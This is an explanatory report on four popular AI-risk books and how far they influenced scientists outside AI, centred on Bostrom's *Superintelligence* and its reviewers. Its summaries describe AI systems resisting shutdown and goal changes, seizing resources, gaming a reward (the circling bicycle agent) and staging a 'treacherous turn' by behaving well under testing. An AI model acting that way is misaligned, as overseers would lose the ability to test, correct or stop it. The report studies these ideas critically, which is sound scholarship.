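# Popular books on AI risk and their influence on scientists outside AI

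## The four books and what would count as influence

Popular books on AI risk explain to general readers why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Four of the best known appeared between 2014 and 2025 and were meant to persuade people outside the field. Scientists in other disciplines are an interesting test of whether the books succeeded, because they evaluate arguments professionally and most have no career stake in this one.

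*Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Its author, Nick Bostrom, was then a philosophy professor at Oxford who also had a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic. He had no particular audience in mind, and says in Fitch's interview with him, *Letter from Utopia*, that he wrote for "an earlier version of myself". His main claim is that if people build a machine far cleverer than themselves, humanity's survival will depend on the machine's goals.

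Stuart Russell, who published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of an AI textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. He wrote the book for "a general audience" but also hopes to make AI specialists rethink their basic assumptions. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to its notice of the book's launch, *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), he argues that people could lose control of machines more powerful than they are, and that designers can prevent this by building machines that are uncertain about what humans want.

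*The Alignment Problem* followed in October 2020. Brian Christian had studied computer science and philosophy and was already a successful science writer. Christian's *Bio / Contact* now also lists a research fellowship at Russell's centre. He told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that he based the book on four years of research and about a hundred interviews. He told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, that he sees himself as an ambassador for computer science to "a more general public", though computer scientists were among his keenest readers. Christian (2020), in *The Alignment Problem*, mainly argues that systems which learn from data often fail to do what their makers want or expect, and that the resulting dangers range from biased sorting of job applications to, potentially, existential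 risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and Soares is its president. The book's *Media Kit* credits both with long careers in AI alignment. They claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that its development must therefore stop at once. MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025) describes the intended readers as "the widest possible audience". Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, describes a slightly narrower audience, the majority who have not followed earlier arguments about AI safety.

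### The basic concepts

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest. A phone app that beats every chess grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would beat the grandmasters and also outdo the best chemists at chemistry and the best diplomats at sensing what people think and feel.

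Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Christian gave Wiblin and Harris an example of how this goes wrong. In the 1990s a group of Danish researchers trained a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. They awarded points for progress towards the goal but forgot to deduct any for moving away from it. The program learned to ride in circles as fast as possible, because half of every circle earned points. It was maximising the score, which was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted.

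An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Engineers can study a car crash and design a safer car, but an existential catastrophe would leave either nobody to learn from it or survivors who could never regain what they had lost. Bostrom told Fitch that he looks for such risks mainly in new technology, because humanity has long survived volcanoes and asteroids but has no such record with machines that do not yet exist.

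The standard versions of the remaining two ideas come from a philosophy paper that preceded *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In it, Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A person with a gift for organisation, for example, could use it to run a hospital or a smuggling ring. Bostrom's own example is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

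Bostrom's thesis depends heavily on what he means by "intelligence", which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He can accept the objection that a truly rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, because a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to see those truths. He admits that a very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Above all, the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one.

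Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which people with different ambitions all file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly anything else they might want to do. An AI with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do more towards it if the system is still running later, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar reason to protect the goal from alteration, since a later version with other aims would stop pursuing it. More computing power and money would also help with many goals. The thesis covers many agents in many situations, but there are exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

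The worry common to much of this literature combines the two theses. People cannot assume that a very capable machine will share their aims, and even a harmless-sounding aim may give it a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### Who counts as an outside scientist

In this report, an outside scientist is a researcher whose main work lies outside AI. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who praised *Human Compatible*, clearly qualifies, as do the geneticist George Church and the economist Ben Bernanke, who both endorsed *If Anyone Builds It*. Judea Pearl, who calls himself a convert of Russell's, does not qualify, because he won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on AI.

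Other cases are borderline. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who studies what computers can and cannot do efficiently. That is a different subject from machine learning, but he shares a discipline, and often a building, with people who work on it. Philosophers such as Huw Price of Cambridge are hard to classify because the orthogonality thesis is itself philosophy and so falls within their own field. Physicists who campaign about AI are also borderline. Max Tegmark holds a physics chair at MIT, but he had written his own book about AI, *Life 3.0*, before he praised either Russell's book or Yudkowsky and Soares's.

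MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* places Tegmark, Price and Aaronson among the endorsers who were already on record as seriously worried about smarter-than-human AI. Their praise may be well founded, but it is poor evidence that the book influenced anyone, and they should be counted separately from readers who had no settled view beforehand.

### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

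Sales are the weakest evidence of influence. They show that people bought a book, though not necessarily that they read it, and they depend partly on organisation. In May 2025 Rob Bensinger, writing for MIRI, asked supporters to pre-order *If Anyone Builds It*, because pre-orders count towards the first-week sales that decide a book's place on the bestseller list. He estimated that 10,000 would probably be enough and 20,000 almost certainly would. He was writing to a community that MIRI had built up over twenty years. There is nothing improper in this, and MIRI later advised against buying copies just to inflate the figures. The book did make the *New York Times* list, but some of those buyers already agreed with its argument.

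An endorsement on a cover or website shows that a named person was willing to praise the book publicly, which is worth something when the title is as blunt as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the people promoting a book choose whom to ask and what to print, so unfavorable replies go unpublished. Endorsements also leave out some approval. MIRI reports that many people in the American government declined to comment publicly on the book, often after praising it in private. People can also endorse a book without agreeing with all of it. On the book's website, the retired general Jack Shanahan recommends its proposals for serious consideration while remaining "skeptical" that AI is on course to cause extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees praised both *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*, and Russell and Christian praised each other, so a total across the four books would count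 some people twice.

A favourable review is better evidence of how a book fares under scrutiny, because an editor usually picks the reviewer, who has to give reasons. But praise quoted from a review can leave out the reviewer's criticisms. CHAI quotes *Nature*'s praise for *Human Compatible*, but the journal's reviewer, the ethicist David Leslie, also wrote that Russell had failed to convince him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. A review also gives only one reader's judgement. Collier, who knows the AI safety debates well, says she cannot begin to guess whether newcomers will find Yudkowsky and Soares convincing.

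The first kind of evidence that directly concerns influence is a reader's own statement that a named book changed what he or she believed or did. One example is Pearl's line that *Human Compatible* "made me a convert", although it is also an endorsement, printed with the praise in the book. Such statements show what the reader thought before and after, but not how many others read the book without changing their minds. They also rely on memory, and people tend to remember the way they formed their views as neater than it was.

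A change of work that the reader attributes to a book is even stronger evidence of influence. Moving a laboratory or changing careers takes effort, and other people can check the dates. But the evidence that the book prompted the change is still the reader's word, and the new work may not reflect agreement with the book. Fitch writes that *Superintelligence* made him want to explore the literary side of how public intellectuals write. The book influenced what he does, but that is little evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

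The best evidence of influence would be a measured change in readers relative to a comparison group. *Reading a book can change your mind* (Hormes, Rozin and colleagues, 2013) is the model for this kind of study, though it doesn't concern AI. The University of Pennsylvania had mailed its entering students a copy of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, Michael Pollan's bestseller about where food comes from. The researchers surveyed students in one psychology course and compared those first-years with classmates from other years, who had not been assigned the book. A year later they surveyed the next intake of the same course to see whether any difference had lasted. This design can show how much readers and non-readers differ, and for how long, without asking anyone to explain their opinions. It is not a proper experiment, because nobody assigned students to the groups at random and the first-years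 also had a lecture and group discussions about the book.

### Self-selection and competing causes

Comparing readers with non-readers can overstate a book's influence, because the readers may already have agreed with it. Suppose a university employs 1,000 scientists in fields other than AI, and 100 of them choose to read one of the four books. Afterwards, 60 of the readers say that AI could threaten human survival, compared with 180 of the 900 non-readers, or 60 per cent against 20. If 55 of the readers already held that view before reading, then 35 of the 40 percentage points of difference existed beforehand, and reading the book raised the total by five people.

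Self-selection is a problem because people who choose to read a book may already lean towards its conclusion. Handing out copies does not entirely remove this problem. Hormes and colleagues found that first-year students who had read more of Pollan's book tended to agree with it more. Reading more may have persuaded them, or students who already agreed with Pollan may have kept reading while others gave up.

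Suppose one of the five who did change is a soil chemist. She reads the book in the same month that a chatbot, which she is using to polish a paragraph, points out a calibration error that two referees had missed. By the end of the month she is worried about AI, and she tells a colleague that the book changed her mind. She may be right. But the chatbot alone might have worried her, or the book might have persuaded her only because the chatbot had frightened her. She cannot tell from memory, because she never experienced that month without the book or without the chatbot. It would help to compare her with colleagues who had the same experience with the chatbot but never read the book, and the comparison would be more informative if copies had been handed out at random.

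Startling AI systems are a plausible rival explanation to the books' influence. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that while working on *The Alignment Problem* he felt "dread in the pit of my stomach" at the first results from GPT-2, a text-writing program that OpenAI announced in 2019. Anyone who read his book in 2020 had lived through the same news.

Publication dates sometimes rule out a book as a cause. Russell writes that by 2013 he was convinced that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity. *Superintelligence* appeared a year later, so it cannot have first persuaded him, though Bostrom's earlier papers could have.

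## Superintelligence (2014): its argument and the readers who credit it

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) begins with a fable. A flock of sparrows decides that life would be easier with an owl to help build nests and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One bird, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning to tame owls before bringing one home. The others think finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. Two or three stay behind and try to work out owl-taming with no owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

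Bostrom's preface states the same worry directly. Humans are weaker than many animals but have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines became more intelligent than people, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way. Because people would build the machines, they could in principle build ones that protect human values, but Bostrom expects this to be difficult. He also thinks there will be only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals.

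Bostrom's argument doesn't require superintelligence to be close. In 2014 he thought a breakthrough was "somewhat likely" to come this century, and he spent most of the book on what would happen afterwards. His website now describes superintelligence as "presumably not very far off".

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom considers five routes to superintelligence. Programmers might write an artificial intelligence. Scientists might scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, which he calls whole brain emulation. A third route is selecting embryos for intelligence. Surgeons might one day connect brains directly to computers. Finally, people and machines might organise themselves into far more capable networks.

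Bostrom expects superintelligence to come from the first route. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review for the journal *Futures*, traces this expectation to the advantages Bostrom sees in digital minds. Their owners can copy them, edit them and give them more memory or processing power, which nobody can do with a human mind. The result might be a humanlike mind that runs much faster, a very large number of minds that work well together, or a mind that is better at thinking. Bostrom told Fitch that speed alone would be enough to reshape the world.

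The argument depends less on when machines reach human level than on how fast they go past it. Bostrom puts the speed into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human developers supply nearly all the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than they do. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain.

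The outcome depends on the recalcitrance. Suppose that a system with twice the intelligence puts in twice the effort. If improvement stays equally hard, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the one before. If improvement becomes twice as hard with every doubling, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, so intelligence rises by the same amount each year and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If improvement gets easier, each doubling takes less time than the last. The formula therefore does not predict an explosion by itself, and nobody could measure the recalcitrance in 2014 because the machine in question did not exist.

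Bostrom therefore has to argue from analogy. One analogy, which he takes from Yudkowsky, concerns the scale on which people measure intelligence. The distance from a village idiot to Einstein looks enormous to humans, but the two brains are almost identical, and the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence could be far greater. Bostrom expanded on this in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile by Khatchadourian (2015). He said researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, without alarming anyone. Their next step could then produce a machine more intelligent than any human genius.

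In his first chapter, Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. Bostrom then says that his case does not need these figures, which is sensible because two past jumps are a weak basis for predicting a third.

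Bostrom concludes that a slow rise to superintelligence "cannot be excluded" but that people should take a fast or moderate one seriously. Brundage admired the book and joined Bostrom's institute the following year, but he thought it "hardly settles the issue".

The speed of the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence matters because it determines whether anyone else can keep up. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the rise takes twenty years, that lead matters little, because rivals can copy, spy, hire away staff or catch up through their own work. If it takes a week, the leader has a superintelligence before the rival has anything comparable. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to get its way across the whole world. The project could then become a "singleton", his term for a single power with no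 effective rivals. Whether that would be a disaster depends on the system's goals.

### Goals and control

Here Bostrom introduces the orthogonality thesis, that a powerful system could have almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that most goals would give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources. If both are true, a system with a decisive advantage would be dangerous unless somebody had chosen its goal extremely well. He argues that catastrophe is the default outcome, meaning the one to expect if developers take no special care.

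In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent's only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the agent has a reason to build more computers. These need matter and energy, and the Earth has plenty of both, so an agent with sufficiently advanced technology might turn the whole planet into computing hardware. Even if it did not dislike people, they would be in the way and might try to switch it off, and nothing in its goal would give it a reason to spare them.

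On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis while working with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in a language that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. The Earth's survival is a weak objection to Bostrom, because he was describing an agent that wanted only to settle the hypothesis and had the power to resist interference. Claude was helping a mathematician who could stop once he had his proof. Bostrom's example is about how much an agent might do for the sake of a narrow goal, and it would work equally well with another unsolved problem.

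Bostrom argues that a kinder goal would not necessarily make a superintelligence safe, because the system might satisfy the wording of the goal in a way that its makers would hate. He calls this failure perverse instantiation. For example, an AI with the goal of making people happy might rewire their brains so that they felt happy whatever happened to them. Brundage quotes a grimmer version from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

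Testing the system first may not help either. A machine that planned well enough would understand that its makers would shut it down if it misbehaved while it was still weak, so it would have a reason to behave perfectly until they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when its behaviour changes the treacherous turn. This is probably the most uncomfortable step in the book's argument for an experimental scientist, because it implies that a safe machine and a dangerous one could both produce a long run of good results.

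The remaining task is to make sure that a superintelligence does what people want, which Bostrom calls the control problem. He divides the methods into two groups. Those in the first group limit what the system can do. Its makers might seal it off from the outside world, keep it deliberately slow or ignorant, reward it for cooperating, or install tripwires that shut it down at the first sign of trouble. He considers these mostly temporary measures, since they require people to outwit something much more ingenious than themselves.

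Methods in the second group shape the system's goals. Programmers could write goals or rules out directly, but small errors in the wording could be disastrous. They could give the system modest ambitions so that it left most of the world alone. They could start from a mind that already had decent motives, perhaps a copy of a human one, and make it more intelligent. Or they could describe a procedure for working out which goals are worth having and leave the machine to carry it out. Bostrom discusses one such procedure at length, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which roughly means acting on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

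A machine that only answered questions might be enough, without anyone building an agent. Bostrom calls such a machine an oracle and thinks it might be safer than an agent, but not obviously safe. He gave Khatchadourian the example of asking an oracle whether a DeLorean, the car from *Back to the Future*, could be made into a time machine. The oracle might start testing hypotheses to find out, and if it had access to a police computer, it might impound a suitable car.

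His practical advice is much less detailed than his account of the danger. He says societies should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and those who develop superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity. He also wants more people to work on the control problem, and he appeals directly to scientists in another field by describing it as a challenge worthy of the next generation's best mathematicians.

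### A difficult book with an uncertain readership

*Superintelligence* began as a chapter in a wide-ranging book Bostrom was writing on existential risks, which also had chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing until he moved it to a new file. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics stayed away for fear of seeming like them. The book is easier to understand as an attempt to make the subject respectable, with its 260 pages of text, 44 pages of endnotes, and many classifications, tables and newly coined terms.

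The book is also full of qualifications. In the preface, Bostrom apologises for an "unsightly smudge" of words such as "possibly" and "might", though he says he placed each one deliberately. He adds that many of his points are probably wrong, and explains in an endnote that he does not know which. Even so, he thinks the alternatives in the literature are substantially worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for the time being, which he calls the null hypothesis. Scientists will recognise the term, but Bostrom uses it loosely. No experiment in the book could reject this hypothesis, and he is arguing about who should carry the burden of proof.

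A notice of *Superintelligence* from the Oxford Martin School, the part of the university where Bostrom also worked, describes the writing as so lucid that "it somehow makes it all seem easy". Bostrom says in the preface that he tried to make the book easy to read but does not think he quite succeeded. He had written for his earlier self and suspected that such readers "could prove a narrow demographic". He still hoped that non-technical readers would follow the main points if they skipped the mathematics and did not mistake each new idea for a familiar cliché.

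He told Fitch that he wanted to draw attention to the risk, break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future. By the time of the interview, he considered the first aim achieved, and he named technical people, funders and influential figures in AI among those who now took the risk seriously. He did not mention scientists in other fields.

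### How the book reached scientists

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Having a university press behind it gave the book standing with academics. It also sold well for such a demanding text, ranking seventeenth on the *New York Times* science bestseller list for August 2014. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman recommended it, which brought publicity but is not evidence of its influence on scientists.

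Some scientists knew the argument before the book was published. Bostrom thanks sixty people in his acknowledgements for extensive discussions, among them the astronomer Martin Rees, the physicists Max Tegmark and David Deutsch, and the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit. He says that ideas from the project were already spreading while he was still writing. If any of these people changed their minds, it could have been because of a conversation rather than the book.

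This complicates the best-known account of the book's reception, Khatchadourian's November 2015 profile, which reports that Singer and Parfit received *Superintelligence* as an important work and that distinguished physicists such as Stephen Hawking "echoed its warning". Singer and Parfit had already discussed the subject with Bostrom. Hawking may have known Bostrom's earlier work, but he cannot have been echoing the book, because he and three co-authors published their own warning in *The Independent* in May 2014, two months before it came out.

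Khatchadourian also quotes Rees, who wrote in January 2015 that nobody knows where the boundary lies between "what may happen and what will remain science fiction". The remark shows that Rees took advanced AI seriously, but he does not credit the book in it. By then he had co-founded a centre at Cambridge for the study of existential risk, so he probably did not need Bostrom to interest him in the subject.

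Many of the sceptics in the profile worked in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought it ridiculous to discuss such things so early. Scientists outside AI in 2015 therefore faced conflicting views, since eminent people in other subjects were recommending the book while many AI researchers thought Bostrom's fears were misplaced. Those who deferred to the experts would have had to reject his argument, unless they decided that skill at building AI does not make a person good at forecasting its long-term effects.

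The profile may have influenced some readers more than the book did. It retells the fable of the sparrows and the comparison with gorillas, explains the intelligence explosion, and takes perhaps an hour to read. Press coverage spread the ideas further, though not always accurately. Brundage complains of articles that tried to refute Bostrom by pointing out the limits of existing AI, when Bostrom's point was that safety work might need decades of preparation. A biologist who says today that Bostrom's ideas worried her in 2015 may therefore not have read *Superintelligence*.

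Progress in AI was also changing minds over the same period. Khatchadourian describes a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, in California, several years before the book, where most participants were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. In early 2015 Tegmark hosted another meeting, in Puerto Rico, which ended in an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". *Superintelligence* was published between the two meetings, but the same years also saw a series of striking results from deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years to be able to describe the content of an image, and a month later Google announced a system that captioned photographs.

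Sweeping claims about the book are hard to assess. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) credits it with doing more than any other book on the subject to move concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". That comparison may be right, since *Superintelligence* had few serious competitors in 2014, but it doesn't show how much of the shift any book caused.

### What individual scientists have said

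Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, is the best-documented case of a scientist outside AI who took up the book at once. He reviewed it for the Swedish magazine *Axess* and translated the review for his blog that September. In *Superintelligence review*, Häggström (2014) calls the book "terribly important". He thought that if it got the reception it deserved, it might prove the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides.

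He does not say that Bostrom changed his mind, and there is good reason to doubt that the book started his concern. He was following the subject before *Superintelligence* came out. According to a footnote to the review, he had already reviewed a published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how quickly an AI could surpass humanity.

The book did affect what Häggström wrote. He had far more to discuss than the magazine had room for, so he began a series of follow-up posts on questions such as whether human values are fundamentally incoherent. In *Superintelligence odds and ends*, an index to the series, Häggström (2014) explains that the book was so thought-provoking that he needed several posts to comment on it. He then wrote his own book about science and technology. According to Bergström (2016), who reviewed it for a Swedish philosophy journal, it often refers to leading researchers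 at institutes in Oxford and Berkeley, and its main message is that the world needs much more research of their kind. Other people can check these changes in his work, though Bostrom was only one of the writers he was reading.

His strongest statement came much later, in the lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (roughly, "AI is the greatest question for humanity's fate"; Häggström, 2025). He says there that in recent years he has come to see AI as more urgent than any other issue, including climate change. By "recent years" he probably doesn't mean 2014. It seems that the book strengthened an existing interest, and that later events then made AI his top concern.

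Such cases leave out readers whom the book did not persuade, such as one commenter on his 2014 review. The commenter could not see how an AI with no body and no means of carrying out its plans could threaten anybody. Someone replied that he should read Bostrom before deciding that he understood the subject. He answered that he had read about half of the book, and that the objection had occurred to him while reading it. He offered to continue if the second half was likely to broaden his mind.

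The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, of the University of New Mexico, is a less clear-cut case. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent, but he didn't come to the subject purely as an outsider. He told Shapira, in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, that his first ten or twenty publications focused on machine learning. By 1996, when his first child was born, he was already "a little bit concerned" about AI and wondered whether building machines that act for themselves was an ethical career. He then spent most of the next thirty years on human psychology. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, drew him back to AI about ten years before the interview. Many of its members were very focused on AI safety.

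*Superintelligence* may have influenced Miller indirectly. He joined the movement at about the time the book was in the news, and Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the people who revived Miller's concern may well have taken some of theirs from the book. But he credits the movement with his return to the subject, and he first worried about it eighteen years before *Superintelligence* came out.

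### Oxford's case for the book's impact

The most ambitious attempt to document the book's influence is *AI*, a five-page case study by the University of Oxford, Bostrom's former employer. Oxford submitted it, under philosophy, to the 2021 round of Britain's national research assessment. Panels grade universities partly on the effects of their research outside academia, and the results help determine public funding. Oxford therefore had a strong reason to present the influence as large, and it chose the evidence. The case study also covers other work by Bostrom's institute.

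The document reports sales of more than 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages. It also says that *Superintelligence* "has reached over 7,000,000 people", which is a much less reliable figure. The only numbers in the document that could account for it are the views of Bostrom's TED talk, more than 4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube, which add up to 7 million. Some people will have watched the short talk twice or stopped after a minute, and most may never have seen the book.

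The university is more modest about how many minds the book changed. It says that "dozens" of people publicly claimed the book had changed how they saw the risk from AI, and it bases this on a collection of social-media posts by members of the public. If "dozens" means sixty, that is about one person for every 4,000 copies sold. The true number is surely higher, because few readers post about how a book changed their opinions, but we can't tell how much higher from a hand-picked collection.

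Two of the identifiable people in the case study credit the book, and neither is a scientist. The author Jude Mace wrote that her interest in superintelligence "began after reading" Bostrom and led to a book of her own. The chief executive of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, named *Superintelligence* among the reasons he became convinced that the risk was important. His organisation has committed about 115 million dollars since 2015 to projects on the potential risks of advanced AI. His is the most consequential change of mind in the case study, and it may have affected scientists indirectly by paying for research, but it is evidence of the book's influence on a funder rather than on scientists.

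Other claims concern the institute more than the book. For instance, after Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2017, the committee recommended more money for doctoral places in AI. That recommendation does not show that anyone on the committee had come to fear superintelligence.

The university also says that the book raised questions for philosophy, political science and economics, which is true of its contents, but it names no economist or political scientist who changed their mind after reading it. The closest example is an anonymous post whose writer says that the book "Makes me want to change fields and work on the control problem". The writer evidently already had a field, but it could equally have been physics, medicine or programming. The writer also treats the problem as important only if the book is correct, and the case study does not record whether they changed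 fields.

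## How scholars outside AI reviewed Superintelligence

Most academic reviewers of *Superintelligence* agreed that its subject deserved serious research, though they were less sure of Bostrom's forecasts. Brundage gave the fullest assessment. He worked on science policy at Arizona State University and wrote about responsible innovation, the study of how societies can steer new technologies while they are still being developed. He thought the book demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can ignore superintelligence for now. He particularly valued Bostrom's work on control, which shows how the safety measures most people would think of first could go wrong.

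Brundage was less impressed by the final chapters. He found it hard to disagree with Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but Bostrom hardly says which technologies are which, or how anyone would change their pace. Bostrom also wants rival AI projects to collaborate, and Brundage wanted to know how competing companies could be persuaded to do so, for instance by investing in one another. He added that AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence arrived.

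Several reviewers were philosophers. Paul Thorn, of the university in Düsseldorf, called the book "systematic and scholarly" and said that if Bostrom's arguments are correct, he has described a very important field of study. Sheldon Richmond, in the journal *Philosophy*, judged the book more realistic than *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's famously optimistic 2005 bestseller about people merging with their machines. Joel Thomas's review, "In defense of philosophy", appeared in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, so its first readers were mostly AI specialists. Thomas praised Bostrom for writing clearly and avoiding overly technical jargon. The *Financial Times*'s science editor, however, complained of opaque language, and the *Telegraph*'s reviewer called the book a hard read, although both thought it worth the effort.

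Much of *Superintelligence* is philosophy, so approval from philosophers is limited evidence of how it fared in other disciplines. The neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed it in Scientific American, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* He wrote that scientists do not understand what they mean by "intelligence", which he found embarrassing, and that this makes any date for human-level AI very uncertain. He still thought human-level AI "may not be so far away". Bostrom can partly avoid the problem by defining intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, but his case for a rapid rise depends on how hard that skill is to increase, which a definition can't settle.

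Dan Gordon made a related complaint in *Machine Smart* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). He had worked in AI in the 1980s, so he is a borderline outsider. Gordon called the book "a serious argument", though he joked that it would guarantee philosophers jobs for life. He mainly objected that nobody knew how to get from the software of the day to general intelligence. He thought it might take only larger systems, or it might take a machine with drives of its own or something peculiar to the organisation of a brain. He asked how anyone could hope to govern the motives of the result without knowing which. He also misread Bostrom as saying that brain emulations would probably arrive before other forms of AI, when Bostrom expects the opposite.

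People who study war and security also reviewed the book. Allison Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* reviewed it with two other books for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal. Berke argued that people can see how difficult it is to build safety into digital tools without imagining a doomsday scenario. A reader who agrees with her can support much of the research that Bostrom wanted without accepting his account of how the world might end. The British defence institute RUSI also covered the book, in Shashank Joshi's *Book Review* (2016).

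The best-known objections from a psychologist and an economist appeared outside the review pages, in essays, a blog and a bestseller.

### Pinker on intelligence and the drive to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, stated his objection in a 2015 essay for the website Edge and developed it in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal, with motivation. In his view, people confuse the two because the intelligence they know best, their own, evolved through natural selection, a competitive process that also gave humans a desire for status and power. An engineer designing a machine need not add those desires. In the Edge essay, Pinker accuses the pessimists of projecting the psychology of the alpha male onto computers.

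Bostrom agrees with a good deal of this. Pinker's claim that intelligence does not determine goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis. They disagree about instrumental convergence. Pinker thinks a machine will seek power only if somebody builds that desire into it. Bostrom thinks planning towards almost any goal could lead a machine to seek power, and his example is an agent whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis and which has no built-in desire for power.

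Pinker also finds it odd that people brilliant enough to build a superintelligence would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which a dangerous machine passes every test while it is still weak. A sceptic can reasonably ask what would then count as evidence of safety.

Russell later answered the same kind of objection in *Human Compatible*. According to *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of the book in Physics Today, he starts with an easy target, the argument that calculators have not taken over the world. He then moves on to more sophisticated arguments, including the claim that AI will lack destructive emotional traits unless people build them in.

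Pinker's objection is very effective against the robots of science fiction, but it refutes Bostrom's argument only if the systems that engineers actually build will not pursue their goals persistently enough for resources and self-protection to matter. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from primate psychology.

### Hanson on whether one project could race ahead

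Robin Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist, so he is another borderline case. Bostrom had used his figures on economic growth. Three weeks after the book came out in Britain, Hanson explained on his blog why he still did not believe that one project would suddenly take over. His central point, which Brundage quotes, was that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

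Suppose a mind consists of a hundred modules that contribute equally to its performance. A team that doubles the performance of one module improves the whole by 1 per cent. To double the whole, it would need a hundred such successes, and the rest of the world has far more people working on the other ninety-nine modules. It makes sense for the team to buy or copy most modules from others, who will copy its invention in return. In such a world, the leading project never has more than a small lead.

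Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of this argument in the debate with Hanson that Häggström reviewed. He pointed out that evolution built human brains to much the same plan as chimpanzee brains, yet people can do things no chimpanzee can. This suggests that fairly small changes to a design can improve many abilities at once. Bostrom's crossover point suggests another reply. Once a system can do the work of an AI researcher, its owner can run thousands of copies and assign some to every module. Hanson's hundred problems would remain, but the project would have enough researchers to work on them.

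The disagreement therefore depends on whether one project could automate its research well before its rivals did. If all the projects did so within a few months of one another, Hanson's picture could still be right, but with much faster progress.

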